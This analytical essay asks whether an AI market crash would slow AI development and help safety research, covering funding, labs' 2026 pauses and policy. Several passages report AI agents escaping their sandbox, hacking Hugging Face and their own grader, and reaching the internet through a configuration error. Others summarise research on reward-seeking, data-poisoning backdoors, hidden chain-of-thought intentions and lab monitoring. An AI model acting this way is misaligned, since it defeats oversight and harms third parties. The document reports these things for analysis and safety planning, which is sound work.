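Falling prices for AI give labs less reason to rush a model out. But if customers still want AI and lenders have become nervous, labs have less money for safety and just as much reason to hurry. Autumn 2026 looked more like a shortage of cash than a fall in prices, since CoreWeave's contracted revenue kept growing while its borrowing costs rose.

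### Share listings and release decisions

Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were under pressure to keep producing better models to justify the multi-trillion-dollar valuations at which they planned to list their shares. Mills also described a lack of trust in the outside groups that evaluate models, because some have close ties to the industry and share its funders. The article did not name any test that a lab had shortened or any release it had brought forward for a listing.

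Competition can change a lab's plans quickly. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on key benchmarks, and the company moved resources away from planned products. This is evidence that labs are racing for speed, but not that they are testing their models less thoroughly.

A listing gives a lab money, which should ease the kind of financial pressure that Cohn and Wardlaw measured. Anthropic's listing raised about $93.5 billion. But a listed company has to report results every quarter, and Charles and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Caskey and Ozel which found that pressure to meet earnings expectations led to more workplace injuries. If Anthropic's revenue fell short of investors' forecasts in a slump, releasing a model a few weeks early would be one of the fastest ways to increase revenue.

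Going public also reveals more about a lab's position. Anthropic's listing documents showed how much it spends on compute and how little of that serves customers, which helps rivals judge how fast it is moving. In *Racing to the Precipice*, with two teams and μ at 2, the average chance of disaster rises from 33% when each team knows only its own capability to 42% when each also knows its rival's. The danger is greatest if the two are closely matched.

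Outside commitments might protect testing from these pressures. On 29 September 2026, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to safety controls and audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. A company in financial trouble could therefore break it with little consequence.

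Gan calculated that requiring every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% would lower the risk from 75% to 53.6%. Labs would offset part of the gain by raising capability research from 50% of compute to 75%, leaving none for serving customers. They can do this only because the model leaves out customer revenue. A lab short of cash could not give up all its customers, so such a rule might slow it more than the calculation implies.

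### Would investors and insurers demand more caution?

Investors who have just lost money may be less tolerant of risk, and unsafe companies seem to be worth less. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a typical increase in a firm's injury rate was followed by a 6.1% fall in its value, though poor management might explain both. A lab that caused a serious accident during a contraction could find it impossible to raise money, whereas investors might forgive it in a boom.

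Competition can also make firms wait. In an economic model of AI safety and competition, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that firms may release AI too early, but may also hold back so that a rival experiments first. Holding back is more tempting for a company that can't afford an accident, provided it has enough cash to wait.

The prospect of paying damages could have a similar effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed private liability would deter companies from releasing unsafe AGI, because they can't be confident that the risk is small. But liability is less of a deterrent to a company that is nearly bankrupt, as in the example of the $20 billion firm. A contraction would therefore weaken the deterrent for the companies most tempted to take risks.

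Compulsory insurance would partly solve this problem. The insurer would have to pay for an accident even if the lab couldn't, so it would have reason to demand tests before release and to charge careless labs more. After large losses, insurers usually raise prices and tighten their terms. Insurance could work for data leaks or faulty medical advice, but no insurer has enough capital to cover the kind of catastrophe in these models.

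Lenders seem less likely to help. Some economists argue that debt forces managers to run a company better, and a small study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw object that the study counted violations found by inspectors, not injuries. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examined firms that had broken the conditions of a loan, which gives creditors the power to demand changes. It found that pressure from creditors to cut costs made those workplaces more dangerous. A lender can slow the race by refusing to finance a lab's next data centre, but one worried about being repaid has little reason to ask for another month of tests on a model that could start earning now.

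## Would safety research keep its money, staff and public support?

A delay helps safety researchers only if somebody keeps paying them while it lasts. AI companies, philanthropists and governments fund the work, and much of the philanthropists' money comes from shares that would lose value in a market contraction. Funding was still growing quickly in autumn 2026, although most of the figures predate the sell-off of 5 November.

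### Who pays for safety research

Many safety researchers work at AI companies, which publish little about what they spend on that work. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in July 2026, according to EconoTimes. In the first half of the year, the company spent about $6 billion on compute that didn't serve customers. If the 6% applies to all of that, safety work received about $360 million of compute in six months.

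Philanthropists publish more. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects the main funders' figures and fills the gaps with best guesses:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
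| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 total. Some money passes through two funders and is counted twice, so the true total is a little lower. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, a 2026 forum essay, puts the total at about $1.6 billion. Either figure is about 0.2% of the capital spending that the five biggest AI spenders plan for the year.

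More than half of this funding comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

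Governments also fund some safety research. Britain announced £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The institute's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million, also takes money from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so a slump could shrink it too. In the United States, two federal agencies are offering universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's research on understanding and controlling AI.

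About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Both totals are rough estimates. Of those working in 2025, roughly 600 did technical research and the rest did policy and other work.

### How much depends on AI wealth

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from a couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who give through the foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient gave away more than $1 billion for all causes in 2025. Other donors provided over $200 million that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, so the couple provided roughly four-fifths of the total.

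Figures in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, from early 2026, imply that Moskovitz was worth about $10 billion. A billion dollars for AI safety in one year is a tenth of that, and if the fortune halved, the same yearly spending would be a fifth. The couple also fund global health and animal welfare. They invested early in Anthropic but moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

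The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Together with Coefficient, it accounts for about two-thirds of the giving expected in 2026. Jaan Tallinn, who is paying for just over half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 grants, co-founded Skype and led Anthropic's first funding round.

Anthropic's listing could produce far larger sums. TechCrunch, a technology news site, estimated that the shares in Anthropic's new charitable fund, the shares its employees have pledged and the shares Anthropic will add to match them were together worth about $156 billion at roughly $95 a share. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) repeated the calculation four days later, when the price was $87.64, and got about $144 billion. The seven co-founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable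 expressions" of intent in its filing.

Only part of this will go to AI safety. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* guesses that about 7% of the company's value will eventually pay for useful safety work, which is about $105 billion at the listing price. Even if the shares fell 90%, that would leave about $10.5 billion, more than six times the essay's estimate of giving in 2026.

Timing is a bigger problem, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. If the price collapsed before then, some donors would probably keep their shares in the hope of a recovery. The essay calls AI safety philanthropists "massively overexposed to Anthropic" and advises them to sell most of their shares as soon as they can.

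Some donors hold AI shares so that they will have the most to give if AI advances quickly, which is when safety research would most need the money. This strategy, called mission hedging, leaves them with less to give in a slump.

A crash could also reduce giving without making any donor poorer. Coefficient says it is hurrying partly because transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. A funder who decides after a crash that it has ten years instead of three has good reason to spend more slowly. That would be sensible if AI progress had stalled, but a mistake if investors had pulled back only because interest rates rose.

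### The loss of FTX's money

Safety research has lost a major funder before. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched a charity called the Future Fund in February 2022. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, for AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million.

In November FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange couldn't pay them. The entire staff of the fund resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Its new managers then tried to recover money that charities had already received. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, agreed to return about $27 million.

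Open Philanthropy, the other big funder, was also getting poorer, as Meta's shares lost about three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022. It paused most new grants of this kind that November and resumed them in January 2023 under a stricter standard.

Funding took about two years to recover from FTX's collapse. In 2024 Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to AI safety work, more than FTX's Future Fund had given to all its causes by mid-2022. Tallinn's fund was steadier, giving $33 million in 2023 and $41 million in 2024. Despite the collapse, the number of people working on AI safety nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025.

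A fall in AI shares would differ from the FTX collapse in two important ways. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a team at a biosecurity nonprofit, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations of shares that Anthropic's employees had earned legitimately. But the recovery after 2022 happened during an AI boom, which helped push Meta's shares back to their old peak by January 2024, and safety donors couldn't count on a similar rise in an AI slump.

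### Cuts to ethics and trust teams

Safety staff inside companies face a different danger, because managers can decide that they are less useful than other staff. Large technology companies made several such cuts in 2022 and 2023:

| Company | What it cut | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter (now X) | Trust and safety staff, from 4,062 in October 2022 to 2,849 in May 2023 | In January 2024 it announced plans to hire 100 moderators in Texas |
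| Microsoft | An AI ethics team, from about 30 people in 2020 to seven in late 2022 and none by March 2023 | The number of people working on responsible AI elsewhere in the company rose from about 350 to over 400 during 2023 |
| Meta | A "responsible innovation" team of about two dozen, in September 2022 | In November 2023 it also split up its responsible AI team |

Australia's online safety regulator obtained the Twitter figures, which also show that the number of trust and safety engineers fell 80%, from 279 to 55. The 100 new moderators would replace less than a tenth of the people who had left. Microsoft recovered better, within about a year of closing its team, but its total includes people who did the work part-time.

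These teams mostly dealt with abuse, bias and the effects of products on users, so they are an imperfect guide to how research on controlling powerful AI would fare. Microsoft closed its ethics team while it was investing billions in OpenAI, so it could have afforded to keep the team.

AI companies can cut safety teams during a boom too. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, which would work on controlling AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, while investors were putting large sums into AI.

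### Cuts and new money in 2026

OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July, as its head of safety left. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company had also disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI said the team remained.

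Two funders have closed or cut back, though falling markets don't seem to be the reason. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave away $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, shut in August, partly because its parent organisation made some kinds of grant difficult. A $10 million fund set up by AI companies has announced no new grants since December 2025 and appears to be winding down.

The new money was much larger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $14–28 million in its main round, then recommended $63 million at the end of September. Lightcone Commons, a new group of donors that includes Tallinn and Moskovitz, raised its estimate for its first round from $15–25 million to about $45 million. Jan Beckers, a German investor, promised €50 million over three to seven years. Nvidia committed computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety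 and security of AI agents.

However, an earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) observed that the large donors, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time. Public interest in AI had not yet brought in much money from new donors. The field therefore still depends on a few fortunes, several of which would shrink together in a market contraction.

### How large a cut would cancel the benefit

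A simple rule shows how much funding safety research could lose and still benefit from a slump. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose researchers get work done in proportion to their funding. A slump lasts L months, AI labs work at a fraction f of their usual pace, and safety funding falls by a share c. A capability that was m months away arrives L(1 − f) months late, provided the slump ends first. By then, safety researchers have done this many months of work at the old level of funding:

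m + L(1 − f) − cL

Without the slump, safety researchers would have done m months of work. With it, they do more than that if safety funding falls by a smaller share (c) than the pace of capability progress does (1 − f).

In the earlier example, labs work at half pace for two years, so a capability that was 28 months away arrives after 40. The table shows how many months of safety work researchers complete before then, and any figure above 28 is a gain.

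| Cut in safety funding | Cut lasts 24 months | Cut lasts all 40 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| 25% | 34 | 30 |
| 30% | 32.8 | 28 |
| 50% | 28 | 20 |
| 75% | 22 | 10 |

If safety funding recovers as soon as the slump ends, any cut smaller than 50% still leaves a gain. If donors stay away until the capability arrives, a 30% cut is enough to cancel the gain. Donors could easily return later than investors, since they may not feel able to give until share prices recover.

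Even a funding freeze could cancel the gain from extra time, because safety funding has been growing. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* estimates recent growth at about 1.6-fold a year. Another 28 months of growth at that rate would pay for as much work as 4.2 years at today's budget. If funding instead stayed flat for 24 months and then grew at the old rate, it would pay for only 3.9 years' worth by month 40, so safety researchers would get slightly less done despite having an extra year.

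But research output may not be proportional to funding. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment appeal by Coefficient, explains that the funder doesn't have enough staff to investigate good uses for all its money. Coefficient expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year. When it hires one fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. So a funder with $1.5 billion to spend and only enough staff to give away $1 billion could lose a third of its money without cutting any grants.

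One commenter was unconvinced and named five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could each use another $10 million. A grantmaker replied that some of those groups want to depend less on Coefficient, and that others could put more money to good use, but not well enough to beat rival proposals. Groups trying to depend less on Coefficient could struggle in a slump, because money from other donors is already harder to find.

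Long grants would also soften a cut. Coefficient recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may not be trustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. If it keeps those promises, both groups could work through most of a two-year slump at their planned size. The Future Fund's grantees learned that promised money may not arrive, but FTX was spending its customers' deposits. Good Ventures is spending a real fortune, so the risk seems smaller for its grantees.

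### Where the staff would go

A slump would put many engineers out of work, and some might turn to safety research. But the field already has plenty of beginners, and more applicants at that level would add little. Its fellowship programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the whole field the year before, and many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

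Experienced people are much scarcer. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it particularly wants staff at leading AI companies to start their own projects. Its Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

Falling share prices would reduce the pay such people give up by leaving. For example, an engineer might earn $300,000 a year in salary and $700,000 in shares, but $250,000 at a nonprofit (all figures are invented). Moving would mean giving up $750,000 a year in a boom, but $400,000 if the shares lost half their value. Anthropic's listing may also make leaving easier, because employees who have become rich can afford a pay cut.

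Others would go to banks, armed forces or ordinary software companies. Some might keep working on AI capabilities in ways that are harder to monitor. In the comments on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025), its author worried that a crash would leave researchers with cheap compute and no managers pressing them to release products. They could then try new designs, which might need less compute and data than today's models. Nobody has good figures on which paths laid-off AI researchers would take.

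Safety organisations can hire quickly if they have money. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field, gives grants of up to $200,000 to people changing careers and decides in 12 days on average. But in a contraction, the largest number of good candidates would become available just when donors felt poor.

### Would a crash discredit the warnings?

Benjamin Todd warned in 2024 that a crash could make people who had sounded the alarm about AI look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble. He expected new policies to be harder to pass for some years, though he didn't think this reaction would be rational. He also feared that lost funding, hostile press coverage and low morale would make one another worse.

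Leicht argues that a crash would damage the standing of frontier AI experts with policymakers, which they earned by being right that AI would advance faster than most people thought. Policymakers keep old memos and meeting notes, and they would compare the experts' forecasts with the headlines. Proposals aimed at catastrophic risks would suffer most, because they rely on the boldest forecasts. Leicht advises experts to keep quiet for a while, since insisting that they never promised high share prices would only remind people of what they did say.

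Remmelt Ellen, the campaigner behind *Preparing for an AI Market Crash*, sees a crash as an opportunity for campaigners. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Ellen argues that executives short of money will struggle to resist coordinated campaigns, that journalists will criticize companies they used to praise, and that the public will be angry about wasted money. Ellen would use that period to push for limits on compute, protections for workers and stronger product liability.

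Ellen accepts much of Todd's argument and predicts that people will "dismiss and ridicule" talk of powerful AI after a crash. In response, Ellen proposes a coalition of people with other complaints about AI, such as artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists and some religious groups. Ellen disagrees with Todd and Leicht about whether the public must believe that AI could become dangerously powerful before binding limits are possible.

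One reader of the essay expected little public anger after a crash, because richer companies would buy the failed labs, people would keep using AI, and only investors would be outraged. Ellen replied that many groups were already angry and that a crash would prompt them to express it.

The warnings are better known than when Todd was writing. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction, and the heads of leading labs then called for a slowdown. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged. After a crash, sceptics would find it easier to dismiss the warnings as advertising, because some of them now come from the companies. But AI's recent achievements in mathematics and hacking would make it harder to argue that the technology's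 abilities were never real.

### The November 2026 votes on data centres

American voters have already shown how they feel about part of the AI industry. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local ballot measures on 3 November, and voters took the side of limits in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures against data centres:

| Type of measure approved | Number |
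|---|---|
| Partial bans | 12 |
| Full bans | 5 |
| Six-month pauses | 3 |
| Zoning rules | 2 |
| Requirements for voters to approve large projects | 2 |
| Statements of opposition with no legal force | 2 |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 |

They also rejected 13 measures that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review of new developments.

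Voters opposed data centres mostly for local reasons. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control as their main concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also reports anger about pollution and credits Black environmental organisers, who had been campaigning for years.

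This supports Ellen's claim that people will vote for binding limits without first accepting that AI might escape human control. But the votes took place during a building boom, so campaigners evidently didn't need a crash to win. And a crash might weaken this movement, because people would have fewer new data centres to oppose.

Electricity bills could keep the public angry. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* reported in late 2025 that American utilities planned to invest $1.4 trillion by 2030, much of it to supply data centres. If the data centres closed, some utilities would probably ask regulators to let them recover the cost of unneeded power lines from all their customers, including households.

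The votes are also a narrow test. More than half of the 40 results were in Ohio, and organisers put measures on the ballot in places where opposition was already strong. A town can keep out a building, but the developer can look for a site elsewhere. Only states or national governments could regulate what a lab trains or how it tests its models.

### Governments that want AI to succeed

National governments have strong reasons to protect the industry. Leicht points out that AI companies depend on political support for permits, energy and favourable treatment under copyright law. A crash would give environmentalists, unions and copyright campaigners an argument for withdrawing that support, but it would also threaten jobs, pensions and the American lead over China, which are the usual reasons for a rescue.

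Andrew Odlyzko, who studied internet traffic during the telecoms boom, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the Federal Reserve would probably respond to a crash by putting huge amounts of cash into the financial system. Wealthy shareholders would gain most from the recovery while taxpayers carried the debt. Odlyzko thought this could lead to "true populist movements". If so, a rescue would keep the companies going but also make the public angrier with them.

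Anger after a crash has produced strong laws before. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which tightened accounting rules, in July 2002, the month WorldCom went bankrupt. It passed the Dodd–Frank Act, a large set of banking rules, in 2010, less than two years after it had rescued the banks. Each law dealt mainly with failures exposed by the crash before it. An AI crash would expose hidden debts and unpaid electricity bills. A law about those would do little to make models safer unless campaigners attached wider limits to it.

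Rescuing a lab might give a government more influence over it than a new law would. The government could make outside testing or a minimum budget for safety research a condition of a loan. But if it is lending mainly to stay ahead of China, it is unlikely to ask the lab to slow down.

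## What could safety researchers do with more time?

Extra time helps a safety project only if the project is short of time. Some projects instead need trained people, compute or access to a capable enough model, and a market contraction can make each of those harder to get. The best evidence of what researchers might do with a delay comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work for a few weeks and then described what their staff had done.

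### What holds safety research back

Some research is slow because each step needs the result of the one before. In August 2026 OpenAI put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff were first running smaller rounds of training, studying how the models behaved and checking that the safeguards worked. Hiring more people would shorten this sequence only a little, because nobody can evaluate a model before it has been trained. A contraction does give researchers more time for this kind of sequential work, provided they keep their jobs.

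Other projects are short of trained people. Anthropic had planned to begin pre-training its next model, the first stage of training, in November 2026, but it postponed the start to January and moved staff to security and monitoring. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In a contraction, a lab that couldn't afford its next training run might lay off idle staff instead of moving them to safety work.

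Compute limits much of the monitoring that labs now do. OpenAI runs detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, that the model produces. The detectors pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which examine what the model did and how it reasoned. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitors.

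If monitoring adds 20% to the compute a task needs, a lab with a fixed number of chips has to cut the monitored work by a sixth. A lab whose compute quadruples every year gains that 20% in about seven weeks, so monitoring barely delays it. If its compute only doubles every year, the same gain takes about three months. A contraction that slows compute growth therefore makes monitoring delay progress for longer, which gives managers more reason to skimp on it.

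Outside the labs, a glut of chips could lower the price of renting them and let a university run more experiments on the same grant. Some useful projects need little compute. Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, used small models to show that harmful training data with little effect by itself can create a hidden backdoor once someone adds clean, contrasting data.

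Access to capable models is often the hardest thing for outsiders to get. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) needed versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. OpenAI doesn't release such versions, so Apollo Research, a safety organisation, did the study with OpenAI.

A contraction would leave existing models in place but delay stronger ones, and a lab with fewer staff might have nobody to spare for a joint study. Governments can also restrict access to models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls.

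### What existing models can still teach

The o3 study is a good example of work that doesn't need a stronger model. The researchers trained each version of o3 to believe that its grader, the system that scores answers during training, wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then tested whose wishes it followed. Versions from later in the run followed the grader's more often, which suggests that RL had taught the model to please its grader. Such a model might behave well only where it expects to be graded.

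OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, more than a year before the study came out. Researchers with the same idea and access could have begun much sooner. If many more experiments like this have yet to be run, a year with no new models would still be productive.

Research on older models has also suggested better ways to train AI. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained earlier Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test built on fictional dilemmas. When the researchers instead trained a model on cases like those in the test, its test score improved but its results in separate audits didn't, so a lab that trains against its own tests can easily mistake a better score for better behaviour.

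That problem is still unsolved. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow situations.

OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Anthropic and others have found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives (Fortune, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their chain of thought. Researchers can test how well this training works on models they already have.

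Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the most direct published case for extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment. He gives no calculation to support this judgement, and he has a commercial interest in AI development continuing. A two-year slump that halved the pace of progress would provide one extra year, the lower end of his estimate.

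Some preparation doesn't depend on AI models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends replacing old software in critical infrastructure and building ways to detect, contain and shut down AI systems that escape their developers' control. It says the second task "needs much more work across the field". Power companies can't replace their control systems in a few weeks, however many engineers they hire, so a one-year delay in AI development could matter a lot.

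### Problems that appear only in stronger models

A long delay would be less useful if the most important problems don't exist yet. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense for this reason. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own and weren't capable of much deception, so he compared studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

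Models can behave differently as they become more capable. In July 2026, for example, a group of OpenAI agents escaped the environment they were meant to stay in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the grader that scored them. Researchers in 2023 could have imagined this behaviour, but they had no model in which to study it.

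A safety team that had spent two extra years on o3 might have been no better prepared for the problems that later OpenAI models raised. In September the company concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes it as the first model the company had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI delayed the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour.

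OpenAI now wants its researchers to write a structured argument about risk before they continue any frontier RL run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* compares these arguments to the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, but says AI is harder to assess because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. If that is right, researchers have to redo part of the safety work for every new model.

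AI systems also do a growing share of research, so slower AI progress means weaker research assistants. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents.

Weaker AI assistants don't by themselves cancel the benefit of a delay. Suppose AI systems do all the safety research, and the amount they get done each month depends on how capable they are. If capability advances at half its usual pace, each level lasts twice as long, so the systems do twice as much work at each level before the dangerous one arrives. The gain disappears if they also have only half as much compute, which could easily happen in a contraction.

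### Is a month worth more early or late?

The philosopher Toby Ord compared early and late work on existential risks in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). People who work on a danger shortly before it arrives can see more clearly what it will be like, so they waste less effort. But early work is better for projects with many steps in sequence, and for building up a field, because the first researchers can train others. Amodei's argument about 2023 is mainly about the advantage of seeing the danger more clearly. Campaigners who want to slow AI as soon as possible can appeal to the advantages of early work.

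A slowdown can provide one of these benefits without the other. In the earlier example, labs work at half pace for 24 months, so a capability arrives after 40 months instead of 28. The table compares that slowdown with an equally long slowdown just before the capability arrives. A model counts as nearly dangerous if it is within two doublings of the dangerous level, or eight months at the usual pace.

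| Slowdown | Dangerous capability arrives | Time with nearly dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 28 | 8 months |
| Half pace at the start | Month 40 | 8 months |
| Half pace at the end | Month 40 | 16 months |

Both slowdowns give researchers 12 more months to train newcomers and finish long projects. But in the early slowdown, all of those months come while models are weaker, so it adds no time for research that needs nearly dangerous models. The late slowdown doubles the time available for that research.

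Nobody can choose when a market crash happens. The two-year lag between ordering chips and using them makes it even harder to predict when training would slow, because a crash in 2027 might slow it most in 2029. A deliberate slowdown can at least begin when a worrying model appears, as several did in 2026.

### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed their work in more than one way:

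| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| Anthropic | The start of pre-training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | Using each new frontier model to improve later ones | The first 14 days after training |

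OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face attack and early signs of Astra's hacking skill. The company isolated risky work more strictly from the internet, removed shared services that an AI might exploit, and began using its own models to test the barriers. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Under the new rules, it aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff couldn't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the work.

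The second pause began after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, five days after it began and hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) linked the two, so the public heard a different explanation for the pause at the time.

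By 18 November OpenAI had gone much further and was training frontier models without live internet access and having teams of models try to break out of their test environments. A model that reached the internet would trigger an automatic pause. A system called Control Room could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. That figure isn't directly comparable with the hour allowed in August, because the August limits also covered the time staff needed to investigate an alert. Models also had to pass a safety review before employees could use them, and another before public release.

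### Did OpenAI need to pause?

OpenAI clearly had reason to stop some of the work. While engineers look for security flaws in an environment, they can't safely leave a model running there if it may be able to escape. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or reach the internet. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

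The case is weaker for the rest of the safeguards. Engineers can write monitoring software while training continues elsewhere, and OpenAI published its November list seven weeks after the second pause ended. Some of those measures may have resulted from the pauses, but the company hasn't said how much of the work it did during them. No similar lab had the same incidents and kept training, so nobody can measure what the pauses added.

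The September incident is evidence both for and against the August measures. OpenAI had just extended its monitoring, and monitors caught the model. But after two weeks of hardening, there was still a configuration error that a model could exploit. Safety researchers sometimes need a failure to see what is missing, and extra time with no models running would not have produced one.

Pausing also interrupted safety research. In August, many kinds of work involving Astra were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which limited the disruption, but researchers who wanted to study its most worrying model still had to wait.

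Neither pause delayed OpenAI's products for long. The company released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about two weeks after announcing the first pause. In late September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

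Anthropic's postponement is easier to connect to its results. Amodei said it let the company put more people on security and monitoring. The engineers who prepare a large training run know the company's systems well, so they would be hard to replace with new staff. However, the count of 18,000 issues doesn't measure their severity, and one flaw that let a model copy itself out of the company would matter more than thousands of minor ones.

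### Proposals for a planned slowdown

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, and cited the pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

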